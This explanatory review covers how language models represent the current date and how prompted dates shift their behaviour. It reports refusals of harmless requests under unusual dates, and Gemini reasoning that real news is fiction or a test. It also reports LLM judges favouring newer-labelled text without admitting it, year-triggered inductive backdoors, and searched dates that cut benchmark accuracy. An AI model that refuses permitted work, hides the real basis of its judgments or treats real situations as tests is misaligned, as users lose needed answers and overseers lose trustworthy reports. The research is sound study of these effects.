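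Developers then fine-tune the model on example instructions and answers to turn it into an assistant. They usually write or generate these examples shortly before release, which favours recent years. In OLMo 2's fine-tuning data, the most frequent year was 2023. A model can therefore learn one over-represented year from the bulk of its training text and a different one from the small fine-tuning set.

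### The present implied by verb tense

Van Adrichem and colleagues first tested base models, which can continue a text but have not had this fine-tuning. They gave each model the prompt "In [year] there" for every year from 1950 to 2050 and compared the probability of past verbs (was, were) with that of present and future verbs (is, are, will). These five verbs received over 90% of the probability on average. The tense-implied year is the first year for which present and future verbs together are more probable than past ones. For example, a model that prefers "In 2022 there were" but "In 2023 there will" has a tense-implied year of 2023.

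| Base models | Knowledge cutoff | Tense-implied year |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B and 1.4B, GPT-NeoX 20B | September 2020 | 2020 |
| Pythia 6.9B, GPT-J 6B | September 2020 | 2019 |
| Falcon-RW 7B | January or February 2023 | 2021 |
| OLMo 7B | February or March 2023 | 2022 |
| RedPajama 7B | June 2023 | 2021 |
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 2022 |
| OLMo 2 1B | December 2023 | 2023 |
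| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | 2024 |

The average error over the 13 models was 0.85 years. An earlier method, which dates a model by how well it predicts successive versions of the same documents, was off by 2.71 years. But all 13 cutoffs fall in 2020 or 2023, so guessing 2023 for every model would have given an average error of only 1.15 years. The table is better evidence that the implied year follows the training data, because models with a 2020 cutoff gave 2019 or 2020, while models with a 2023 cutoff gave 2021 to 2024.

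Adding a month to the prompt only reduced the average error to 0.75 years. More than half of that error came from OLMo 2 7B, which gave January 2029 and missed by five years. The other 12 models were off by less than five months on average.

Eight of the nine models that missed the cutoff year gave an earlier one. A lag in writing would produce this pattern, because text that describes 2022 in the past tense only starts to accumulate in 2023. Counts from OLMo 2's web corpus support this. The first year with more present and future verbs than past ones was 2017 among sentences containing "in" and a year, and 2020 for the exact phrase "In [year] there". After training on this corpus, the implied present was 2021 for the 1B model and 2022 for the 7B model. Late in training, a smaller amount of text from a curated corpus moved these forward by two years, to 2023 and 2024. The same two counts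 in the curated corpus also gave 2023 and 2024.

The models' answers about recurring events suggested an even earlier present. When the base OLMo 2 models were prompted to name the latest Winter Olympics host, Nobel laureate or British prime minister, only 4% of their answers were current in 2023, while 81% were real but out of date.

### How the digits of a year determine the tense

To find where the tense is set in OLMo 2 7B, van Adrichem and colleagues ran the model on two prompts with different years. They copied the value along a single direction in its internal state, at the last token of the year, from one run into the other. If this direction records whether the year is past or future, copying the value should change the verb. They found such a direction in layers 4 to 22. Copying a random direction gave the intended tense in only 14% of pairs, the same share in which the tense was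 not supposed to change.

The direction also responded to numbers that were not years. In the early layers, copying it from the 1789 in "999 - 1 + 1789 is", or from similar sums, gave the intended tense in over 90% of cases. From layer 24 on, the rate was 15% or lower. The model therefore seems to process a four-digit number in a sum much like a year in the early layers, and to distinguish the two only in later layers.

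Switching off parts of the network at the year's last digit changed the model's preference between tenses more for future years than for past ones. The researchers tested 35 past and 35 future years, and could target the last digit separately because it has its own token. They suggest that the model chooses the tense as soon as the digits allow it. "199" can only begin a past year, but "202" can begin 2020 or 2029, so the model needs the last digit to tell past from future. On this account, the size of the digit matters because it places the year before or after the present. The experiment did not compare odd and even digits.

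### The present a model states when asked

The stated year is the model's answer to a question about the current year. Van Adrichem and colleagues used ten prompts, such as "Today, the year is" for base models and "As of today, what is the year?" for fine-tuned ones, and averaged the years the model produced. The table shows the results for OLMo 2 1B. The spread is the standard deviation across prompts, and the last column is the probability the model gave to the year it produced.

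| Training | Most frequent year in that stage's data | Stated year | Spread in years | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web corpus | 2008 | 2015 | 2.3 | 4% |
| Curated corpus | 2010 | 2011 | 15.0 | 6% |
| Released fine-tuning | 2023 | 2023 | 0 | 60% |
| Fine-tuning repeated by the researchers | 2023 | 2023 | 0 | 48% |
| Fine-tuning without years | none | 2021 | 0 | 19% |

Before fine-tuning, the model's answers varied widely, with a spread of 15 years. Their average, the 2011 in the second row, is close to the corpus's most frequent year, but the individual answers were very different. After fine-tuning, all ten prompts produced 2023. The 7B model's stated year was 2016 after both stages. The frequency of a year in pre-training text therefore predicts a base model's stated year poorly.

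Fine-tuning could have this effect because it teaches the model to answer questions consistently, or because its examples often mention 2023. To separate the two explanations, the researchers removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the data. A model trained on the remaining examples answered 2021 on nine of the ten prompts and gave no year on the other. Learning to follow instructions was enough to make the answers agree, but not to bring them to 2023. The remaining examples may still have contained some information about the date, such as the names of recent products or politicians.

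The researchers also trained eight models on data in which they shifted every number from 1000 to 9999 by a constant. Adding 18, for example, turned 2023 into 2041. The stated year matched the shift to within one year in all eight models. This is the clearest evidence that the years in the fine-tuning data determine the stated year. The tense-implied year behaved differently, as the next table shows. The table's last two columns come from a separate test, in which the researchers left the years in the training data unchanged and named the target year in the system prompt.

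| Target year | Stated year, shifted data | Tense-implied year, shifted data | Stated year, prompt | Tense-implied year, prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 | 2020 | 1988 | 2022 |
| 2005 | 2005 | 2020 | 2005 | 2020 |
| 2008 | 2008 | 2020 | 2008 | 2020 |
| 2017 | 2017 | 2020 | 2017 | 2020 |
| 2029 | 2030 | 2029 | 2029 | 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 | 2040 | 2041 | 2024 |
| 2058 | 2058 | 2050 | 2058 | 2030 |
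| 2223 | 2223 | 2022 | 2223 | 2023 |

Shifting the data into the past left the year implied by the model's tense at 2020, whatever the target year. Van Adrichem and colleagues count the 2017 target as a near success because the error is only three years, but the model's tense also implied 2020 when the target was 1988. Shifts into the near future had some effect. They write that the implied year falls back to about 2020 for targets beyond 2041, but their table gives 2050 for a target of 2058.

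Even there, the model did not switch cleanly from one tense to the other. For each year from 1900 to 2250, the researchers calculated the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct tense. A model that gave each tense a probability of one half every time would average 0.69, assuming natural logarithms. The averages were 1.24 for the 2041 target and 1.52 for 2058, so the model must have strongly preferred the wrong tense for many of these years. The tense-implied year is only the first year for which present and future verbs are more probable than past ones, and the preference may reverse in later years.

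Editing the model's weights also changed either the year its tense implied or the year it stated, without changing the other. Edits aimed at the tense brought the implied year to within six years of all eight targets but left the stated year at 2022 or 2023. Edits aimed at the stated year matched every target, while the implied year stayed between 2020 and 2023.

### What a model does with "It is 2030"

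An evaluator who wants to know how a model would behave in 2030 can put "The current year is 2030" in the system prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this sentence with 351 target years from 1900 to 2250. They had fine-tuned their version of OLMo 2 1B with "The current year is 2023" as its system prompt, so it had learnt to use such a line. The model stated the target year in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by its verb tenses matched the target in only 1.7%. Without this training, the rates were 50.7% and 1.4%.

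The implied year always stayed between 2019 and 2030. It happened to match when the target year was 2029, but when the target was 2041, the implied year was 2024. A model that defaults to 2024 may answer "2041" when asked for the year and still write "In 2035 there will be", so asking for the year does not confirm that the model treats the new date as the present. If its behaviour doesn't change, the evaluator cannot tell whether the date doesn't affect that behaviour or the instruction changed little beyond the year the model states.

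The split between 94.6% and 1.7% comes from one small model, and others vary widely. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B stated the correct year every time and matched the tense 53.3% of the time, the highest rate of any model tested. Qwen3.5 9B also stated the correct year every time but matched the tense only 1.1% of the time. In Gemma 3 4B, the tense matched more often (39.9%) than the stated year did (23.1%). Larger models were not consistently better at either. The tense measure is strict, since an implied year of 2031 counts as a failure when the target is 2030, even though both tenses are natural for events in the current year.

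### Dates found by searching every year

OLMo 2 continues to answer under an unlikely date, even if its verbs don't fit the date. To see how much a date could harm the model's answers, Zahran and colleagues searched about 3.7 million date strings, with years from 0000 to 9999 and some impossible days such as 31 February. Because testing all of them would have taken too long, their program used the model's gradients at each of 50 steps to estimate which dates would change the output most, then measured the output divergence of up to 512 candidates on 32 prompts. They chose the final date either by its divergence alone or by how much it lowered accuracy on a second set of prompts, and reported its effect on 96 further items.

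Five of the resulting losses were significant after correction for the number of comparisons, all of them in the two Llama models.

| Model and benchmark | Date | Baseline accuracy | Loss (points) | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 17 January 3846 | 70.8% | 36.5 | 36 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 1 May 1342 | 87.5% | 28.1 | 29 | 2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, IFEval | 28 September 1963 | 67.7% | 20.8 | 24 | 4 |
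| Llama 3.2 3B, IFEval | 1 July 1963 | 67.7% | 18.8 | 23 | 5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 25 February 1941 | 69.8% | 18.8 | 19 | 1 |

Changing one plausible date to another corrects about as many answers as it spoils. With implausible dates, almost every answer that changes goes from right to wrong, so these dates must be doing something other than randomly changing answers where the model was nearly undecided.

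Zahran and colleagues read all 41 answers that went from right to wrong for Llama 3.2 3B under the dates chosen by divergence alone, on MMLU and IFEval. They counted 25 refusals, 10 wrong answers and 6 remarks about the date that broke one of IFEval's formatting rules. One prompt asked for a text without commas, and the model used commas in an opening sentence explaining that 1 July 1963 was not a valid date. Only 6 of the 25 refusals mentioned the date, the year or the cutoff. Most of the others were generic, along the lines of "I can't help with that", so a reader who saw only the answer would have no reason to suspect the date.

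For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers instead searched automatically for phrases typical of refusals. The search marked 33 of the 36 lost answers under the year 3846 as refusals, and 21 of the 29 under 1342.

A model that refuses to answer may still have the knowledge it needs. When Zahran and colleagues scored Llama 3.2 3B by the probability of the answer letters, without letting it write a reply, the 1941 date lowered its MMLU accuracy by 5.2 points instead of 18.8. The letter scoring that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used would therefore have missed most of this effect. However, the baseline was also lower under this scoring, at 55.2%, so the model had fewer correct answers to lose.

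### The cutoff line and the rest of the date

Llama's template prints "Cutting Knowledge Date: December 2023" directly above the current date. If the current date is set to 1941, the system prompt implies that the model's training data ended 82 years in the future. Zahran and colleagues changed or removed this line for Llama 3.2 3B to see whether the contradiction caused the refusals.

| Cutoff in the prompt | MMLU loss, 25 February 1941 (points) | IFEval loss, 28 September 1963 (points) |
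|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 18.8 | 20.8 |
| 1900 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| 3000 | 7.3 | 12.5 |
| No cutoff line | 7.3 | 3.1 |

A cutoff of 1900 puts both dates after the end of the training data and removes most of the loss. A cutoff of 3000 reduced the loss by about 60% on MMLU and 40% on IFEval, even though both dates still come before it, which suggests that the contradiction is not the whole cause. With only 96 items per version, the smaller differences in the table may be chance. The results support only the conclusion that the content of the line affects the loss. The order of the two dates cannot explain Llama 3.1 8B's largest loss either, because 3846 comes long after the cutoff.

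The year alone does not explain the losses either. Zahran and colleagues kept the day at 14 July and tried about 50 years between 0001 and 9999. Llama 3.1 8B never lost more than 5.2 points on MMLU or GSM8K. On MMLU, its score fell 36.5 points with 17 January 3846 but rose one point with 14 July 3846. On GSM8K, its score fell 28.1 points with 1 May 1342 but did not fall with 14 July 1342. If the model refused because 3846 is an absurd year for the present, it should have refused on both days. The losses come from particular combinations of day, month and year, although a date found to lower scores on one benchmark can also lower them on another. For example, 17 January 3846 also lowered the model's GSM8K score by 16.7 points.

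For Llama 3.2 3B, the year mattered more. Its IFEval score fell by 5 to 21 points for the years tested from 1800 to 1990 and recovered by 2000. On MMLU, the day could again make a large difference. The score fell by 5.2 points with 14 July 1963 and by 19.8 points with 1 July 1963. Neither pattern fits a simple rule about implausible dates.

An evaluator is unlikely to come across these strings by accident. The largest drop in accuracy from a date drawn at random from any year was 10.4 points, which was not significant. Zahran and colleagues also tested 1 January 1970 and 1 January 2000, two dates that a misconfigured clock can produce, and neither lowered accuracy by more than 6.2 points in any model.

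### Models that kept their accuracy

The other four models, SmolLM3, Granite, Mistral Small and gpt-oss 20B, had no significant loss on any benchmark. Under the dates chosen by divergence alone, 5 of their 16 scores fell, 10 rose and one stayed the same. Their templates also print a cutoff, and the search chose a date in 1913 for Mistral and one in 1842 for SmolLM3, but neither model refused any benchmark questions. The largest drop was 15.6 points, for gpt-oss on IFEval with the date 31 December 2016. Most of the lost answers were again ones the model never finished.

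Zahran and colleagues then ran a more powerful search that found a separate date for each of 32 prompts. These dates flipped up to 28% of the four models' items, but accuracy moved by no more than 6.2 points. The models' answers were sensitive to dates but did not become systematically worse. The tests are too small to exclude every loss. In 13 of the 16 cases, the confidence interval rules out a drop of more than 5.2 points, but on IFEval a true loss of 9 to 17 points remains possible for three models.

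Old dates can make both Mistral and Llama models refuse more requests. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, Mistral refused 12% under its baseline date and 24% under 25 February 1941. Under the same 1941 date, the refusal rate rose from 6% to 22% for Llama 3.2 3B and from 9% to 24% for Llama 3.1 8B. Granite, SmolLM3 and gpt-oss showed no such rise. A date may lead a model to refuse a request it was already close to refusing, even if it never leads the same model to refuse an astronomy question.

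### Deployed models that dispute the true date

Real systems would not use a date like 3846, but a correct date can also conflict with the year a model assumes it is, if enough time has passed since training. The documented cases mostly concern Google's Gemini models. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy received access to Gemini 3 a day before its release. In a November 2025 post that van Adrichem and colleagues quote, he wrote that the model "refused to believe me that it is 2025" and kept inventing reasons why he must be tricking it. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* explains that the model's pre-training data ran only through 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. Once it could look up current information, it accepted the date and apologised. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* quotes its claim to be suffering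 from "temporal shock".

A correct date in the system prompt didn't always help. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes the model editing a newsletter about recent events in AI, with a system prompt that gave the date as 18 November 2025. According to the visible summary of its reasoning, the model placed that date in the future, questioned whether GPT-5 existed, and decided to edit the text as "a purely fictional scenario". This could affect the edits, because a model that treats news as fiction might check whether the text is consistent but not whether it is true.

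Gemini 3 Pro still produced such reasoning three months later, when it could search the web. Jeff Kaufman's *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026) describes asking it who leads the US Department of War. It gave the correct name, but its reasoning suggested that the search results, dated 2026, came from satire or an alternate reality. For another question, it concluded that the results were "almost certainly simulated" and that someone was testing it, citing the prompt's date of 12 February 2026 as support. Kaufman reports that the final answers were nearly always reasonable, so the main drawback was the extra processing. Like OLMo 2 with a prompted year, Gemini could use the new date in its answer without treating it as the present elsewhere, but Kaufman's examples cannot show whether the two behaviors have the same cause.

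A simpler explanation for some of the earlier complaints is that the model had no current date to read. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the correct date in the consumer app, but in AI Studio, Google's site for developers, it assumed the date was May 2024. Someone replied that the consumer app has tools for finding the date. Another user had shown the model a security camera picture, and it responded that the year on the picture was wrong. In a second thread, *Gemini 2.5 Web browsing cutoff of June 20, 2024?*, the model reported checking several news sites before settling on 20 June 2024, but its report is weak evidence that it checked any.

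Missing data cannot explain every case. Van Adrichem and colleagues also cite a September 2025 post by the software developer Simon Willison. When he asked Nano Banana, a Google image model, about events in December 2024, the output described that date as being in the future, although the model's documented cutoff was June 2025. A default present that lags behind the end of the training data, as in most of the base models above, would produce this error. These reports cannot show how often the error happens, because people post the failures they notice and rarely the ordinary answers. They also cover only Gemini 2.5, Gemini 3 and Nano Banana, so they do not show whether newer models make the same mistake.

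## Months, years and document dates that carry associations

Models can learn associations with a date from training text, as well as whether the date is past or future. Writers connect December with holidays and 1941 with the Second World War, so a date might bring these subjects into an answer where they don't belong. Unlike the random changes in benchmark answers, an association shifts answers in a consistent direction. If a model gives shorter answers on ten unrelated tasks when told it is December, the month is probably the reason, since ten random changes would all be reductions only once in 1,024 cases. Five shorter answers and five longer ones would look like noise. Llama 3.2 3B's strong response to January dates does not by itself show an association, because a large effect may not have a consistent direction.

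### The "winter break" claim

In late 2023, many ChatGPT users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy. Jeffrey reports in *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled* that one user asked the model to fill in a data file and got a single row to use as a template. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints and said it had not updated the model since 11 November. Some users suggested that the model had learnt from its training text that people work less in December.

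The developer Rob Lynch tested this idea by giving GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task under two system prompts, one with the month given as May and the other as December. In his post, which Willison reproduces, he reports collecting 477 answers for each month. They averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, which is 4.9% shorter. A t-test gave p < 2.28 × 10⁻⁷, meaning that if the month had no effect on average length, a difference at least this large would occur less than once in four million such experiments.

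Others could not repeat the result. Ximalaya Technology Team's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?* describes an attempt with 80 answers per month that gave a p-value of about 0.089, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Van der Watt (2023) reports in *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* that Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, objected to the t-test because the lengths were not normally distributed, and found no significant difference with a more suitable test. These were probably the same attempt, because the first used ChainForge, a prompt-testing tool that Arawjo helped create. Jeffrey writes, without giving details, that someone independently reproduced Lynch's result.

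The failed replication is weaker evidence against the claim than it seems. Lynch's p-value implies that answer lengths had a standard deviation of about 630 characters. With that much variation, a test with 80 answers per month would detect a true difference of 212 characters only about 55% of the time. The replication's p-value of 0.089 corresponds to a difference of about 170 characters. If the December answers were again shorter, which the summary does not specify, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −30 to 370 characters. That range includes both zero and Lynch's 212, so the two results are compatible.

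Arawjo's objection to the t-test also matters less with large samples. Averages of 477 answers are close to normally distributed even when the individual lengths are not, unless a few lengths are extreme. A test designed for non-normal data often compares ranks instead of averages, so it can give a different result from a t-test. If one December answer in ten were half the usual length and the other nine were unaffected, the average would fall by 5%, close to what Lynch found, but a rank test with 80 answers per month would detect the change only about a fifth of the time. Van der Watt does not name the test or say whether Arawjo applied it to Lynch's answers or his own.

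The larger problem is that Lynch compared only two months on one task. With 477 answers per month, it is very likely that the two prompts produced different average lengths, but he could not show that December was the reason by collecting more answers. Replacing May with another month or slightly rewording the prompt might have changed the average just as much. If all twelve months had random effects, December would still produce the shortest answers one time in twelve. Testing every month on several unrelated tasks would have separated these explanations, although the Ximalaya Technology Team puts the cost of the original test at about $28 per run.

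Matei Zaharia, chief technology officer of the software company Databricks, told CIO Dive that text written in December might be less detailed than text written in May, and that a model could have learnt this. He added that the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The p-value makes it unlikely that chance in sampling the answers explains the difference, but the model may have responded randomly to the changed word in the prompt.

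Even a real December effect would not explain the complaints very well. Answers 5% shorter are a much smaller problem than refusals to do the task. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* reports that users noticed refusals after Thanksgiving, which fell on 23 November. Fortune (2024) reported in February that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought ChatGPT should now be much less lazy. The month had also changed by then, so any improvement does not help identify the cause.

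The winter-break claim is still a single result, from Lynch's comparison on a 2023 model, and no one appears to have published a repeat on a later model. In the closest work, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested every date in 2024 and found no trend over the year shared by all nine of their models. But they measured accuracy, and a model can write less without making more mistakes. Zahran and colleagues measured length and found that switching between two plausible dates changed it by an average of 5% in Mistral Small, 11% to 17% in four other models, and 27% in SmolLM3. These averages count increases and decreases alike, so they do not show whether any month produces shorter answers.

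### Political candidates in different years

Associations can also affect a model's opinions. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) studied how fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can change a model's behaviour elsewhere, sometimes only when the prompt gives a particular year. As a baseline, they asked GPT-4.1 without this fine-tuning to score fictitious political candidates, some pro-Israel and some pro-Palestine. The year in the prompt affected the scores, most strongly when it was 2026, and the researchers could not explain why.

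The version of GPT-4.1 in common use dates from April 2025, so news coverage from 2026 cannot be the cause. Its training data could contain only plans and predictions for that year. The model may have linked 2026 to something in those texts, extended a pattern from earlier years, or responded differently to an unfamiliar number. One set of candidates on one topic is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

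Without the baseline, a researcher could mistake this variation for an effect of fine-tuning, as the invented figures below show. Each figure is the number of points by which a model scores one candidate above the other.

| Year in the prompt | Unmodified model | Fine-tuned model | Effect of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4 | 6 | +2 |
| 2026 | 12 | 14 | +2 |

Fine-tuning added 2 points to the model's preference in each year. The preference also grows by 8 points between 2025 and 2026 in both the unmodified and the fine-tuned model, so someone who tested only the fine-tuned model could mistake that growth for a response to the year learned in training. Only comparing the two models within each year gives the right answer. If the fine-tuned model were instead compared with the unmodified model's average over the two years, which is 8, fine-tuning would seem to lower the preference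 by 2 points in 2025 and raise it by 6 in 2026.

This comparison also needs more data. If each of the four preferences in the table has a standard error of 2 points, the effect of fine-tuning in one year has a standard error of √(2² + 2²) = 2.8 points. The difference between the two years' effects combines all four errors, so its standard error is √(4 × 2²) = 4 points. A 5-point difference between the years could therefore easily arise by chance, even though it is more than twice the standard error of any single preference.

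### Newer publication dates in rankings

There is more evidence on document dates. Many search systems first collect candidate passages with a fast keyword method and then have a language model reorder them. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, tested whether false publication dates affect the reordering. They used 129 queries from two public test collections in which human assessors had already judged the passages' relevance.

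For each query, a model ranked 100 passages without dates. The researchers then put a line such as "Published on: 2025/01/01" before each passage and had the model rank them again. They gave the newest date to the lowest-ranked passage and moved the date back one year for each passage above it, so the top passage was dated 1926. A model that ranked only by recency would have nearly reversed the list.

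They also ran a simpler test on four open models. Each model chose the more relevant of two passages that the assessors had rated equally relevant. The researchers then dated its choice 1 January 1980 and the other passage 1 January 2025, and asked again. The reversal rate is the share of pairs for which the model changed its choice.

| Model | Average rank shift, by collection | Largest shift of one passage | Change in average year of top ten | Reversal rate |
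|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.6 and 3.8 | 95 | +3.2 and +3.0 | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 and 2.3 | 86 | +1.3 and +1.9 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1.8 and 2.0 | 79 | +1.3 and +1.4 | not tested |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.0 and 5.3 | 93 | +3.9 and +4.8 | 25.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.6 and 2.4 | 83 | +2.8 and +2.2 | 21.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.5 and 3.7 | 81 | +2.0 and +2.8 | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.9 and 2.3 | 87 | +0.8 and +1.5 | 8.9% |

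Fang and colleagues conclude that all seven models favour newer text and that larger models favour it less. The rankings alone do not support this, because any reshuffling of the list would produce similar figures. The top ten passages start with the ten oldest dates, so any passage that moves up into the top ten makes the group newer, whatever the reason for the move. For example, if the passage at rank 40 replaces the one at rank 10, a 1965 date replaces a 1935 date and the average year of the top ten rises by 3, which is about the change they report for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

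The researchers also divided the list into groups of ten and found that the top of the list became newer and the bottom older. A random shuffle would do the same, adding 45 years to the average of the first group and taking 45 from the last. The average rank shift cannot show a preference for newer text either, because it counts movement in both directions. Some movement would be likely even without dates, because the first ranking started from the keyword order and the second from the model's own order. The model saw only ten passages at a time, so it compared different groups each time.

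The test on pairs has a similar weakness. The newer date always went to the passage the model had rejected, so every reversal counts as a preference for newer text, even if any added line would have caused it. Models often have only a slight preference between equally relevant passages, which makes these choices the easiest to reverse. A control, such as putting the same date on both passages, would show how many reversals happen anyway. In Zahran and colleagues' study, changing the current date flipped a median of 6.6% of benchmark answers, so noise might explain much of the 8.9% reversal rate for Qwen2.5 72B. Noise is less likely to explain the 25.2% for Llama 3 8B, although irrelevant text could also disturb that model more easily.

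Experiments on language models as judges avoid this problem by swapping the dates. *The Silent Judge* (2025) asked a model to choose the better of two responses, one labelled as written in 2025 and the other in 1950, then swapped the labels and measured how much more often the model chose the first response when it had the newer label. If a judge picks the first response 65% of the time when it is labelled 2025 and 35% when it is labelled 1950, the shift is 30 percentage points. Random changes should favour neither label, so they should mostly cancel out.

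GPT-4o shifted by 30 points on ELI5, a set of questions with answers for non-experts, and by 16 points on LitBench, a set of creative writing. A Gemini model shifted by 16 points on ELI5 and 4 on LitBench. These results are better evidence of a preference for newer text than the ranking study, even though they come from fewer models.

Someone who read only the judges' explanations would miss most of this preference. In *The Silent Judge*, none of the explanations acknowledged the label. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), a later study that used the same pair of years, also found that judges rarely mentioned it.

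### When newer text should rank higher

Preferring newer text is reasonable when the answer may have changed. For a question about interest rates or the latest version of a program, a page from 2025 is usually more useful than one from 1980. For a proof of Pythagoras' theorem, the date hardly matters. In subjects such as medicine, an old passage might still be correct, but a reader has good reason to check. A fair test would therefore compare questions whose answers go out of date with those whose answers don't. Fang and colleagues did not report separate results for the two.

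The prompts asked only for relevance, which makes the preference for newer text harder to defend. But the false dates were also informative, perhaps unintentionally. A 1926 date on a passage about smartphones contradicts the text, so a model could rank the passage lower because it looks unreliable, even if the model has no general preference for newer text. The pairs, dated 1980 and 2025, have the same problem when the subject is recent.

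How useful the date is also depends on what else the model can judge. A story reads the same whichever year is printed above it, so the 16-point shift on LitBench is an artefact if the task is to pick the better story. On ELI5, a 1950 label might make a judge doubt a scientific explanation it cannot check, and that could be sensible. GPT-4o and Gemini both shifted more on ELI5 than on LitBench, which is consistent with this explanation, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

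Publication dates on web pages are an unreliable guide to how new the content is. Fang and colleagues point out that most page updates are minor, and that correcting a typo can be enough to reset the date shown. Site owners already use this to rise in search results. A model that treats the date as evidence of new content would also favor these pages, and could rank them above older but more authoritative ones.

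### A month without a year

The post *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?* collects questions that name a month but no year, so the model has to supply the year. Asked the question in the title, GPT-4.1 answered "Yes". It also answered that mammoths were still alive in December, and described the social status of Black people in Alabama in June as "Enslaved". Most people would take these questions to be about the most recent December or June. The post reports that any month gives similar answers, so the month's associations are not the cause. The model seems to answer for a period that fits the rest of the question.

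A particular day can still change a model's answer. When asked whether the people ruling Germany on 7 December were Nazis, GPT-4.1 gave "yes" a probability of 100%, compared with 20% for 12 December. The post's explanation is that Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, so the model answered as if it were 1941. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning gave about 50% for both days but much less for 4 December, which is harder to explain with Pearl Harbor alone. These results come from single questions, not a systematic test.

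It is also hard to decide when such an answer is wrong. People sometimes assume an old year too, as in one commenter's example, "Who attacked America on September 11th?" Another commenter first took the Obama question to be about December 2016, his last full month in office. Without the current date, a model cannot identify the most recent December with certainty. Asking "Which year?" may be the best response, and GPT-5 did something like this more often than GPT-4.1.

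Several commenters blamed the instruction to answer with one word, which rules out a clarifying question and makes the question look like part of a history exam. This can explain some of the answers, but GPT-4.1 still placed June "during the era of segregation" when it could write a full sentence about Alabama. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasoned before answering, interpreted the mammoth question as being about whether the species had ever lived through a December and never considered the most recent December.

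Another possible explanation is that training text often lacks a date. A person who reads "in June" in a forum post knows roughly when it was written, but a model in training may see the same words without anything to show the year. Missing dates should affect every model, however, so they would not by themselves explain why GPT-4o gave the expected answers more often than GPT-4.1. The post also suggests that newer training methods encourage such guesses, but this is speculative.

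A current date in the prompt might be enough to prevent the error. One commenter could not reproduce any of the answers with Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's website, where the system prompt includes the date. The post's author reproduced some of them with Claude models that had no system prompt. In a third test, Claude Sonnet 4 interpreted "June" as June 2025 and responded that this was after its knowledge cutoff. The website's system prompt contains much besides the date, so these reports do not isolate the date's effect. A test could isolate it by adding only a current date to the same questions.

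## Memorised outcomes in questions about past dates

A model needs the year to answer "Who was the US president in 2012?" because the year determines which fact is correct. In a forecasting question, however, a past date can prompt recall when the task is to predict. If a prompt says that it is November 2008 and asks for the interest rate a year later, the training data almost certainly contain the answer, and the date may lead the model to recall it. Researchers often test forecasting with past dates because they can score the answers immediately, instead of waiting a year to score a forecast about next year. Recall is harder to notice than an inconsistency, such as giving an event a higher probability by an earlier deadline than by a later one, because a remembered figure looks like a good forecast.

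### Lookahead bias and context bias

Lookahead bias is the error that arises when a model is tested on forecasting past events and its training data includes the outcomes. It usually makes the model look better at forecasting than it is.

Context bias instead arises because a model can draw on more background information about periods that its training data cover than about the future. When asked to forecast from May 2021, it can use information about vaccines and government stimulus even if the prompt mentions neither. A forecaster in May 2021 also had this information, so using it is legitimate. But the model will have no such background for a date two years after its release, so a test on 2021 can still overstate how well it will forecast from that date.

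High accuracy alone does not reveal either bias. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) point out in *Total Recall?* that people use language models for forecasting because they expect them to be good at it, so a high score may reflect real forecasting skill. One test is to look for correct answers that nobody could have predicted.

In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, Sarkar and Vafa (2024) gave Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, part of Zoom's call with investors from 5 September 2019 and asked for the company's risks in 2020. The answer included "COVID-19 pandemic", although the name "COVID-19" did not exist until February 2020. They repeated this with 1,000 company calls from September to November 2019, each time telling the model to consider only information up to the call. "COVID-19" appeared in 6.8% of the answers. "Pandemic" or "disease outbreak" appeared in 8.0%, compared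 with 2.2% when the model predicted risks for 2019 from calls in 2018.

In a second test, the model was given the biographies of the two candidates in US House of Representatives races and had to name the winner. It was right in 70% to 80% of races with margins between 0.5% and 2%, whose outcomes researchers usually treat as close to random. Sarkar and Vafa downloaded the biographies after the elections, so this result is strong evidence of recall only if the biographies do not reveal who won.

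### The same figures under a false date

A name like "COVID-19" can show that a model is recalling an outcome, but only for a few periods. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) introduces a method that works for any past date. The method gives a model the same economic figures with a real past date and with a false date in 2030, then compares the forecasts. The table shows the two versions of one prompt.

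| Part of the prompt | Real date | False date |
|---|---|---|
| Use no knowledge from after | 15 May 2002 | 15 May 2002 |
| Today's date | 15 May 2005 | 15 February 2030 |
| Federal Reserve interest rate | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| GDP growth over a year | 3.6% (first quarter of 2005) | 3.6% (fourth quarter of 2029) |
| Inflation over a year | 3.5% (April 2005) | 3.5% (January 2030) |
| Forecast the rate for | 15 May 2006 | 15 February 2031 |

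A forecaster who obeyed the first line could use only the three figures and general economics from before May 2002, so the date should make no difference and repeated forecasts from the two prompts should have the same distribution. If the distributions differ, the model has probably used memorised information about 2005 or 2006. The false date is years later than anything in the training data and later than any year these models would treat as the present.

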